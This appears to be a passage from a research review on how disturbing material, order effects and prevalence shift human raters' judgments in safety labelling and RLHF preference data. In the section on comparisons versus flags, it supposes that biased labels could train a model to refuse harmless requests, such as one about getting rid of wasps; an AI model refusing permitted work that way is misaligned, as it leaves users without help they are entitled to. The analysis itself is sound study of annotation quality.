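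In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Alexander Jordan tried more natural sources of disgust. They sprayed a novelty "fart spray" near some participants and sat others at a filthy desk. In two further studies, people wrote about a disgusting experience or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. The smell made people judge more harshly in general. The desk, the memory and the film did so only among people who said they pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

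In a 2011 study by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, participants drank a bitter herbal drink, a sweet punch or water, and rated the moral wrongness of six acts from 0 to 100. The acts included shoplifting, taking bribes and eating one's own dead dog. The lecture notes *Moral Intuitions and Emotions* give the average ratings as 78.3 after the bitter drink, 61.6 after water and 59.6 after the punch.

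The table gives effect sizes as Landy and Goodwin calculated them. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A positive d means disgusted people were harsher.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, study 1 | Hypnotic trigger word | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, study 2 | Hypnotic trigger word | 63 | 0.25 |
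| Same study, story without wrongdoing | Hypnotic trigger word | 63 | 0.81 |
| Schnall and colleagues, study 1 | Bad smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Schnall and colleagues, study 2 | Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Schnall and colleagues, study 3 | Disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Schnall and colleagues, study 4 | Film clip | 133 | 0.27 |
| Schnall and colleagues, pilot | Hand in a gooey substance | 43 | −0.12 |
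| Eskine and colleagues | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

Suppose half of a calm group would flag a borderline item. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a shift of 1.16 standard deviations would raise that share to about 88%, and a shift of 0.04 would raise it to 52%. It would be strange for a bitter drink to influence ratings so much more than a film or a vivid memory, but small experiments often produce results this far apart.

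### What fifty studies add up to

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, that made people disgusted before or during a moral judgment. The pooled effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. An effect of this size would raise the share of people flagging a borderline item from 50% to about 54%. Disgust accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments.

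Even that estimate may be too high. Published studies had an average effect of 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, as one would expect if researchers and journals had left null results unpublished. The small published studies also fell mostly on one side of the average, though chance should have scattered them evenly. Landy and Goodwin used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side and adds them. It added 10, and the estimate for the published studies fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. This correction is rough because small studies can have larger effects for other reasons, such as inducing stronger disgust.

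Landy and Goodwin call 0.11 a plausible upper bound because many of the experiments could have caused disapproval as well as disgust. People watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict, and people seated at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter who put them there. Disapproving of one person could easily make someone judge the next more harshly, and researchers would then attribute the result to disgust.

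This is a flaw for studying disgust. But a rater who has just watched someone torture an animal also feels both disgust and disapproval, and if the disapproval spreads to the next item, that is still carryover. So 0.11 may be an upper bound on the effect of pure disgust without being an upper bound on the effect of a violent or hateful item.

The figure most relevant to benign items comes from 13 studies in which disgusted people judged acts that were not wrong. The effect was d = 0.21, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.37. This is larger than the effect for acts that were wrong. It would be surprising if disgust really distorted judgments of innocent acts more, and with so few studies the difference may well be chance. Published studies again showed a larger effect (0.33) than unpublished ones (0.14).

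How disgust is induced seems to matter too. Counting each study once, bad smells and tastes had an average effect of 0.50, images and films 0.15, and reading, imagining or remembering something disgusting 0.08. Moderators mostly look at things and red-teamers mostly read, so neither job involves the smells and tastes that produced the larger laboratory effects.

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Their claim of confirmation has some support. The pooled effect was in the direction they had predicted, and smell had a larger effect than most other sources of disgust, as in their own experiments. The meta-analysis could not test whether the effect is limited to people who attend closely to their bodies, because too few studies had measured this. The average effect of 0.11 could therefore reflect a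 few strongly affected raters among many unaffected ones. Landy and Goodwin defended their reading in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate* (2015).

### Repeating the experiments

The large effects have replicated poorly. In 2008 Schnall and two other colleagues reported that people who washed their hands after the *Trainspotting* clip judged less harshly. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the study with 126 people instead of 43 and found no difference, although they had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

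The bitter drink received the most thorough test. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined 11 repeats of the original study, with 1,137 participants and the same six stories. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7, against 1.4 for water. But their moral wrongness ratings averaged 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after a sweet fruit punch. The gap between the bitter drink and water was less than 2 points, compared with nearly 17 in the original study.

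This evidence rules out a large effect more firmly than a small one. Ghelfi and colleagues showed that the true difference was probably smaller than 0.30 standard deviations in either direction. Landy and Goodwin calculated that a simple experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. The difference between the bitter drink and water was close to that size, but the result for the sweet drink makes disgust a poor explanation for it.

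Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, had 498 people in Japan spend six minutes writing about either something that had nearly made them vomit or an ordinary day at home. The participants then judged 16 acts, some of them innocent, such as making brownies with macadamia nuts when the recipe called for walnuts. Recalling the disgusting experience made no difference to any kind of judgment, with effects between −0.05 and 0.03. An earlier Japanese study with the same kind of memory task found an effect of 0.88.

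The people who wrote about something disgusting did not report feeling any more disgusted than the others. Either the memory never upset them much, or the feeling had faded by the time they answered. The researchers asked about mood only after the moral judgments, because asking earlier might have led people to attribute their feelings to the writing task, which would have removed the effect. Anyone testing raters in a safety queue would face the same difficulty in deciding when to ask about mood.

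*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, is much more favourable to this view. It pooled 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40, on a scale that can be read like d. But 49 of the studies were correlational, and many of these show only that easily disgusted people tend to have stricter morals. For studies of disgust as a passing state, the effect was 0.30. Salvo and colleagues also left out unpublished studies, in which Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. The meta-analysis includes the original bitter-drink experiment but omits its 11 repeats.

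The rater in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 75 more of 900 benign items when c fell by 0.30. If c fell by only 0.11, the rater would wrongly flag about 25 more and catch two or three more harmful ones. These figures are rough because they treat the spread between people's ratings as if it were the noise in one rater's impressions, but it would still matter to a team buying labels whether Landy and Goodwin or Salvo and colleagues are closer to the truth.

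Landy and Goodwin are probably right, because their meta-analysis included the unpublished studies and the best later replication found little effect. The lecture notes *Moral Intuitions and Emotions* reach roughly the same conclusion about the two meta-analyses. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), an introduction to the debate, still treats the question as open and describes several ways to reconcile the findings.

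### From a bitter drink to a safety queue

None of these experiments resembles a labelling shift. Most exposed people to one brief source of disgust unrelated to the acts they judged. Raters see disturbing material repeatedly, and they judge the next item on the same screen while answering the same question. This gives the feeling more chances to build up and makes it easier to confuse with a reaction to the new item.

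Some of the results in Salvo and colleagues point the same way. When people felt disgust at others and then judged others, the effect was 0.68 across 12 studies. When their disgust had no particular target, as with a bad smell, it was −0.03 across eight. Footage of cruelty causes the first kind of disgust. Red-teamers are harder to classify because they prompted the model to produce the vile reply and may feel disgusted with themselves. In seven studies of people who felt that way and then judged someone else, the effect was −0.21, which is not distinguishable from zero. All three figures come from small, inconsistent sets of studies, and the differences between them became less certain when the researchers removed outliers.

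But similarity between items could also restore the contrast effect. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how moods combine with reactions, describes an experiment in which people spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The unpleasant room left them less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their own housing. A plausible reason is that people readily compare a room with their own housing but not with their whole lives. Annotators might likewise compare a crude threat with a beheading video, so the video might make the threat look milder and, an hour later, make a customer's complaint look worse.

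Another problem for this view is that the strong feelings disturbing material produces have an obvious cause. Schwarz and Clore point out that people are *in* a bad mood but angry *about* something, and that an emotion with a clear source is harder to misread. Schnall and colleagues used this to explain why plunging a hand into goo had no effect in their pilot. Raters who feel sick after viewing disturbing content also know why. Anthropic's warning to its red-teamers about upsetting content identified a likely source of their feelings, much as the interviewer did by asking about the weather.

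Landy and Goodwin were sceptical of that explanation because nobody has said in advance how much disgust is too much, so researchers could use it to excuse any failure. They also observed that the bitter drink had produced one of the largest effects, even though it was an obvious source of disgust. That effect has nearly disappeared in replications, so their second objection is much weaker than it was in 2015.

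Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it fades, when it leaves an irritable mood with no apparent cause. If so, a rater's added harshness should grow over the first several items after a disturbing one, as the rater stops thinking about the cause, and then disappear with the mood. This pattern would distinguish the idea from a contrast effect, under which the rater would never become harsher than someone who had seen only calm items.

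Attention may also matter. Van Dillen and colleagues found that disgust made people judge more harshly only if they were poor at controlling their attention, and Cameron and colleagues found an effect only in people who had trouble telling their negative emotions apart. If these results hold, a tired rater late in a shift might be more susceptible than a fresh one. But both studies compared different people, and neither tested how the same person's judgments change with tiredness.

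Raters are often judging a machine, which may also matter. Moretti and di Pellegrino showed people disgusting pictures and had them play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Disgust led people to reject more unfair offers when they thought a person had made them, but made no difference when they thought a computer program had. The study was small and its effects improbably large, but it raises the possibility that leftover disgust would influence judgments of users' messages more than judgments of a model's replies.

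The wording of the label could also change the result. In *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited*, Pillaud and Ric studied a task in which people see a pleasant or unpleasant image and then judge an unrelated symbol. People usually like the symbol less after an unpleasant image. Pillaud and Ric suspected that people simplify the task to a yes-or-no question, "Is it pleasant?", and answer it based on the image. In three preregistered experiments, slightly changing the response options cancelled or reversed the effect. Raters choosing between "harmful" and "harmless" might therefore show a shift that disappears when they are asked instead which rule, if any, the item breaks.

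## The view that the shift is small and mostly washes out

Most labelling is more routine than the experiments on contrast and disgust. A worker reads a tweet, picks an option and moves on to the next one. Studies of records from this kind of work find that the order of items changes the labels, but usually only slightly. On the sceptical view, a disturbing item should influence the next label about as little as any other item does. Tiredness would explain much of the change over a work shift, and the rest would cancel out once several people had labelled the same items in different orders.

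A shift could be small without cancelling out, or large and still cancel out, so the two claims need separate evidence.

### Fifty tweets in a row

The closest test to safety labelling used tweets, many of them abusive. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels that 908 Americans had given to 3,000 tweets. The researchers had randomly divided the tweets into batches of 50 and randomly ordered each batch. Each person judged whether each tweet in one batch contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labelled each batch, which gave about 44,550 judgments of each kind.

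People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Overall, they called about 30% of the tweets hateful and 57% offensive. If the whole decline came from a change in the criterion, c, then c would have risen by roughly 0.1. That is about as large as Landy and Goodwin's estimate for disgust, but in the opposite direction. The decline must level off at some point, because at the same rate the hate speech figure would fall below zero within a thousand tweets, but nobody followed these people past fifty.

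Beck and colleagues suspect that fatigue or boredom explains the pattern. Survey researchers have long known that people take shortcuts as a questionnaire goes on, settling for answers that are good enough. A tired rater who skims would miss some abuse and flag less. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, since it would push the hate speech rate up towards 50% and the offensive rate down.

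The team also compared five versions of the labelling screen. One version put both questions on a single screen, two split them across two screens, and two asked one question about all 50 tweets before the other. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of version and question, and neither contrast nor assimilation explains which five. Every version involved about the same amount of work, so fatigue could have had a similar effect in all of them.

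However, the contrast view predicts the same decline. People who arrive with everyday standards and then read a batch in which more than half of the tweets are offensive should gradually judge tweets as milder. The data can't separate contrast from fatigue, because all fifteen people saw a given tweet at the same position.

Because the order was fixed, the tweets at the end of the batches may also have happened to be milder. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent judgments would give, but people judging the same tweet often agree. By a rough calculation, allowing for that agreement would make the errors two to three times larger. The decline in offensive labels would then be barely significant, and the decline in hate speech labels would not be significant.

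When collecting the labels for *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to different versions of the screen, including two that asked about offensive language and hate speech in opposite orders. People called 59.0% of the tweets offensive when they judged all 50 for offensive language first, and 54.4% when they had already judged the same tweets for hate speech. The hate speech rate was 33.5% in a first pass and 31.8% in a second. Because the tweets were identical, a chance run of mild ones can't explain the drop, and people do seem to become slightly more lenient as a session goes on. The cause might be tiredness or having already read and judged each tweet once.

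Neither analysis compares tweets that followed disturbing material with tweets that followed bland material. Both measure drift, and carryover from disturbing items could be larger or smaller than the drift.

### One item back

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether each label depends on the one just before it. They fitted this equation to four sets of labels from paid online workers:

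label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × gold label + noise

The gold label is the best available answer, from experts or, for translations, from the average of at least 15 workers. If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁ is zero. It is positive if labels lean towards the previous one (assimilation) and negative if they lean away from it (contrast). For the two tasks with yes-or-no answers, the researchers used a logistic version of the equation and controlled for how often each worker said yes.

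The table gives β₁ for the workers whom the researchers classed as good.

| Task | Answer | β₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second text follow from the first? | Yes or no | −0.169 |
| Did this event happen before that one? | Yes or no | −0.567 |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 0 to 100 | +0.030 |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | 0 to 100 | −0.01 (not significant) |

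The yes-or-no figures are on a different scale from the others. A worker who says yes half the time after a no would say yes about 46% of the time after a yes in the first task, and about 36% in the second. The shift in the second task isn't small. Neither effect was significant across all workers, possibly because some people gave the same answer to every item.

A negative β₁ could come from the gambler's fallacy rather than contrast. The fallacy leads people to expect even short runs to be balanced, so a worker who has just said yes expects the next answer to be no. Mathur and colleagues cite evidence of this among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A rater who has flagged three items in a row might hesitate over the fourth for the same reason, whether the three were beheading videos or mild insults. An ordinary order effect could therefore look like a lenient shift caused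 by disturbing material. The equation can't separate the two effects because β₁ combines the influence of the previous item with that of the previous answer, which Wilson's model treats separately.

In the translation task, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by only 0.03 standard deviations, while the translation's actual quality had about 25 times as much effect. The effect of the previous score shrank with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence task to 0.015 in the last third, whereas fatigue would be expected to make it grow. Mathur and colleagues think workers were still getting used to the scale at the start. Among workers whose scores failed the quality checks, the effect was 0.192 and did not fade. Choosing careful raters may therefore considerably reduce order effects.

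The headlines are the only emotional material of the four. Workers rated each headline for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative it was. No single emotion showed a significant effect. When the researchers pooled the ratings, they found a slight negative effect of −0.03, which disappeared among workers whose ratings tracked the experts' reasonably well. This supports the view that the shift is small, but there were only 100 headlines, a worker gave six other ratings between one anger rating and the next, and a sad headline is unlikely to upset anyone much.

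*Affective Priming Score* (2025), which concerns order effects in emotion data, describes an earlier experiment with a contrary result, in which people tended to give a neutral face the emotion of the positive or negative picture before it. This is assimilation, and a neutral face after an unpleasant picture is a fair stand-in for a benign item after a disturbing one. However, people in that study were naming emotions, and a rater who applies a written policy has more to go on than an impression.

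Order may also matter more when one kind of item is rare. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (Qarout, Checco and Demartini, 2016), 120 online workers each judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. Order made no detectable difference when half the documents were relevant, but when only three were, workers did best if they saw those three first and worst if they saw them last. Workers who saw the 27 irrelevant documents first marked many of them as relevant, which resembles the way categories widened in the experiments of Levari and colleagues. The difference was in precision, the share of documents marked relevant that really were. It only just reached significance (p = 0.007 against a cut-off of 0.008), and all the documents concerned a single topic. If the result holds, reassuring findings from evenly mixed queues may not apply to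 queues where harmful items are rare.

### Drift in recent projects

Some recent labelling projects have checked their own annotators for drift. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two experienced researchers label 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Annoyance is much milder than horror, but it is still an emotional reaction. The two annotators later relabelled 80 early items without being told which ones they were. One gave the same label as before 76% of the time and the other 84%. Few items moved into or out of the "annoying" category, and the moves roughly balanced.

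The first annotator felt more and more annoyed as the work went on but labelled hardly more items annoying at the end than at the beginning. The second annotator labelled 5% of items annoying in the first fifth and 9% in the last fifth, a rise that could be chance (p = 0.07).

In the same study, Zamaraeva and colleagues came close to measuring carryover directly by looking at the five labels after each of six especially blatant items. The first annotator found 9% of these items annoying, compared with 11% of the rest, and the second found 5% annoying, compared with 9%. Both differences are in the direction of a contrast effect, but neither is significant. With at most 30 items following a blatant one, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

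Annotators' feelings may be a poor guide to their labels, so their reports of having changed deserve some caution. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator said afterwards that several subjective texts in a row had probably made the next ones seem more objective, which would be a contrast effect. Two annotators rated 250 of the texts again four months later, and their new scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their old ones. Most of these texts were chosen because they had caused strong disagreement the first time, so some instability was to be expected. Carryover is one possible cause, along with forgetting, mood and second thoughts.

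Drift can also make labels less consistent without moving them in any particular direction. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60. All three students, two of them especially, became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were no longer thinking hard about each tweet. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the biggest gain in speed came early, when agreement was still high.

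Agreement depended most on when the students worked. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the students spread their work over more days as exams and deadlines approached.

The figure of 0.98 may be less reassuring than it looks. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute are probably working through the batch in the same order and at the same pace, so they have just read the same tweets. Any carryover would affect all of them in the same way and could even increase their agreement. A team that checks its labels only by comparing raters could therefore miss a shift they all share.

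Comparing each rater with their own earlier labels would catch more of these shifts, but *Consistency is Key*, a review of the literature on language data by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, found that papers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), on systems that choose between a classifier's answer and a human expert's, used the collection of hate speech tweets from which Kern and colleagues drew their sample. That collection has no record of how any annotator's accuracy changed over a session, so the experiment used invented curves of decline and fatigue. The claim that drift is small therefore rests on a handful of projects, none of which used material as disturbing as what moderators see.

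### When averaging works

The second half of the sceptical argument is statistical. Suppose that each rater's score for an item has three parts:

score = true severity + b × (what the rater saw before) + random error

The number b is the strength of carryover. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, the content preceding a given item varies between raters, and its influence averages out along with the random error. Averaging 15 raters shrinks this noise by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. If every rater sees the same order, the carryover term is the same for all of them, and averaging does not reduce it.

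Crowdsourcing teams often gave every worker the items in the same order, as in the datasets that Mathur and colleagues studied, where the researchers had shuffled the items only once. Translations that followed a high-scoring sentence got better scores than those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's scores and still 0.12 with the average of 15 workers' scores. Averaging that many scores would have reduced independent noise by almost three quarters.

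Some of that gap may be due to the sentences themselves, because the comparison does not adjust for their real quality. A β₁ of 0.030 would produce a gap of only about 0.07, so the sentences after good translations were probably a little better by chance. The argument about a fixed order does not depend on the exact size. As a simple remedy, Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker.

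A fixed order also hides carryover. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into parts due to the item, the rater, and the situation, which varies from one occasion to the next and includes things like tiredness or a noisy room. Carryover would normally count as situational error. But if every rater sees a harmless question after the same death threat, they may all find it slightly sinister, and an analyst would conclude that the question is hard to judge.

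Individual shuffling keeps comparisons between questions fair by making the items that come before each question similar on average, but it doesn't remove the average effect of the queue. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that comparisons between their groups of items are less exposed to drift than the absolute rates are. Shuffling is more reliable for finding out which of two models produces more harmful replies than for estimating what share of replies is harmful.

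Routing items to different queues is a more serious problem for this view. Suppose that a disturbing item makes the next item look 0.3 points worse. In a shuffled queue where one item in ten is disturbing, every item looks 0.03 points worse on average. Now suppose that an automated filter sends any question about killing or poison to a specialist queue where six items in ten are disturbing. A question about killing wasps would look 0.18 points worse there on average, while a question about pancakes in the ordinary queue would look 0.03 points worse. Averaging over fifteen raters, or a thousand, would not remove this 0.15-point difference, even if each rater saw the items in a different order.

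This kind of sorting is common, and not only in content moderation. Beck and colleagues point out that items are often ordered to suit model training, as in active learning, where software chooses the examples that would improve the model most. Benign items that resemble disturbing ones are the most likely to appear beside them, and are also the items whose labels are easiest to shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about strain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer and then train a language model to produce replies that score well. If a share f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring some kind of reply by δ, the overall preference for that kind of reply rises by f × δ, however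 many raters there are. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and regular exposure to disturbing material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation would make the average shift harder to measure, but no larger. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how strain or recent exposure affects preference labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis to test.

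### From the labels to a trained model

A shift in the labels does harm only if the model learns it. Kern and colleagues tested whether a change in labelling conditions can affect a classifier. They trained separate copies of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, on the labels from each of the five versions of their screen. All five sets of labels covered the same tweets.

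| Version of the screen | Called offensive | Called hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

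Screen layout changed the labels more than position in the batch did. Classifiers trained on the different sets of labels varied in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for flagged and unflagged tweets, from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Their predictions for the same tweets also differed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, ranged between pairs of classifiers from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Hate speech classifiers trained on labels collected in a second pass through the tweets needed more examples to reach an acceptable standard.

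The hate speech results give this view some support. The classifiers agreed with each other much more than the labels did; the majority labels from different versions of the screen had an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Training seems to smooth out much of the inconsistency in human judgments, but it can't remove a consistent shift. If raters always flag more of a certain kind of item, a classifier will probably learn to do the same.

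The experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the difference came from the screens, because a separate group of about 180 people used each version. Two groups using the same version would also have produced somewhat different labels and classifiers, and Kern and colleagues did not train classifiers on two such groups for comparison. They did not vary what people had viewed beforehand either, so the effect of carryover on a model remains an inference. The work on emotions that *Affective Priming Score* describes provides a hint of this effect, since models of emotion in speech performed better after training on labels that the preceding items had influenced less.

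In RLHF, training could enlarge a small shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which raters should be evenly split between two replies but prefer one of them 53% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores the favoured reply about 0.12 higher. If training then reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of the language model producing that reply rather than the other would grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds would more than triple. Real training stops short of this optimum, and a reward model has to fit many pairs of replies at once, so the actual change could be much smaller.

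### Why comparisons are safer than flags

Many harmlessness labels are comparisons, and these have a protection that yes-or-no labels lack. A common model of how people choose the less harmful of two replies, A and B, is

P(A preferred) = σ(h_B − h_A)

where h is how harmful each reply seems and σ is the logistic function. If B seems one unit more harmful than A, σ(1) is about 0.73, so 73% of raters prefer A. Suppose that leftover disgust makes everything look half a unit worse. Both h_A and h_B rise by 0.5, the difference between them is still 1, and 73% of raters still prefer A. A constant shift, however large, cancels out within every pair, even when all the raters share it.

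A shift that narrows the difference, as in the range-frequency model, does not cancel out. If carryover halves the difference from 1 to 0.5, the share of raters who prefer A falls from 73% to 62%. Most raters still choose correctly, so a reward model could learn the right order. But it would need roughly four times as many labels to establish that order with the same confidence, and it would underestimate the difference.

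The cancellation also fails if carryover affects only one of the replies. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of wasps, and one reply recommends an insecticide while the other declines to help. Raters choosing on harm alone might normally find the two equally harmless and split evenly. After reading a poisoning plot, they might judge the insecticide reply half a unit worse and the refusal no worse. They would then choose the refusal 62% of the time, and a model trained on their labels would learn to refuse harmless requests.

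For a yes-or-no label, the rater compares a single item with a threshold t, so P(flag) = σ(h − t), and no other term in the formula offsets a change in h.

| Effect of carryover | Raters who prefer the milder of two replies | Raters who flag an item exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 50% |
| Everything looks 0.5 worse | 73% | 62% |
| Every difference halves, including the distance from the threshold | 62% | 50% |

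Refusal judgments work the same way as flags. The rater has only the request and a standard to judge by, so if the request looks worse than it should, the judgment shifts too.

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people also agreed more with one another when they compared captions than when they scored them from 1 to 5, and the comparisons took about as long. But comparisons can't replace flags entirely, because the less harmful of two replies may still be unacceptable. In Anthropic's early red-teaming project, a general shift in a worker's standard would have cancelled out when they chose between replies but changed their scores for whole attempts.

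## Whether the shift follows a rater into the next queue

A rater who moves from a disturbing queue to a calm one should at first be more lenient than usual if contrast is the main influence, and harsher if leftover feelings matter more. Either shift should fade, and on the sceptical view there should be hardly any shift.

Experiments on rare targets suggest that people who are told after each answer whether they were right learn how common the targets are, and may also carry that expectation into the next queue.

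### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier experiment in which people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. They missed many more weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) found that people watching traffic videos missed even very dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare.

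*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. This shift in criterion was very large (1.80 on a scale that can be read like Cohen's d), while sensitivity did not reliably change. The average may be too high, because small studies found the biggest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, but the direction of the shift is almost certain.

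Reluctance to flag can be a sensible response to a calm queue. If all mistakes are equally bad, a rater makes the fewest by setting the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. For the rater in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half the items are harmful and about 1.1 when 10% are. In a queue of 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, raising c from 0 to 1.1 would cut the rater's mistakes from about 160 to 70. But the number of harmful items missed would rise from 16 to 54.

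This is the opposite of prevalence-induced concept change, in which people flag more of the doubtful items when clear cases become rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest the two effects come from attending to different things. The table shows how the same rater would judge 100 items if the criterion stayed at 0.

| Harmful items | Items flagged | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
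| 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | about 23 | 1 or 2 | about 14 |

In the calmer queue, a rater who gets feedback will notice that almost every mistake is wrongly flagging a benign item, and will become more reluctant to flag. A rater without feedback can't see these mistakes, but may notice that they are flagging only half as often as before. They might suspect that they have become too lenient and start flagging more.

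### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, tested this with the dots from the original experiments. They analysed data from 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. A second experiment, in which people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results.

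The order of the two conditions mattered. People who did the feedback condition first had just seen 400 dots, few of them blue. When the next set began, half the dots were blue again and the feedback had stopped, but these people were still reluctant to say "blue". With the shapes, this reluctance prevented concept change altogether. People who had learned that targets were rare sometimes rejected even the clearest ones.

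*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports a similar experiment with photographs of blood cells, some of them cancerous. Twenty-five novices and 21 medical professionals judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, half of the first 120 cells were cancerous, compared with 20% of the rest.

Novices who started without feedback had an average criterion of 0.04 for the first 120 images. For novices who had just finished the feedback set, it was 0.89 on the same kind of mix. At the novices' d′ of about 0.7, that difference would cut the share of cancerous cells they flagged from about 62% to 30%, and the share of healthy cells from about 35% to 11%. The second group's criterion did not recover within those 120 images. It was 0.83 over the first 60 and 0.91 over the last 60.

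The professionals were less affected. Their criterion was 0.55 after the feedback set and 0.37 without it, in groups of only 12 and 9 people. They may have already expected cancer to be rare because of their jobs.

In this experiment, feedback produced the low-prevalence effect in both novices and professionals, but removing feedback did not reliably produce concept change. Lyu and colleagues mention a study of fingerprint examiners with the same result. Concept change appears most reliably with simple material such as coloured dots, where people have to decide for themselves what counts as blue. A safety policy gives raters more guidance, though perhaps not much more for borderline items.

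### From one block to the next

The closest match to a change of queue is Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*. In this study, 803 people used a phone app, where users compete to label medical images, to judge whether each picture of skin showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Many were medical students, and some had no medical experience.

The images came in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of a block, and people either learned after each answer whether they were right or got no feedback, which made four kinds of block. The blocks came in random order, and the app did not tell people which kind they had. People could do up to four blocks a day for six days. Wolfe discarded blocks in which people scored close to chance, which left 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

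| First block | Effect on the next block |
|---|---|
| 50% melanoma, with feedback | People flagged more |
| 20% melanoma, with feedback | People flagged less |
| 50% melanoma, no feedback | No clear effect |
| 20% melanoma, no feedback | No clear effect |

The shifts after feedback were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 in Cohen's d. These values are relative to the spread across pairs of blocks, so they don't convert directly into a number of wrong flags. People flagged more (or fewer) moles as well as melanomas, and d′ barely changed, as one would expect if only the criterion had moved.

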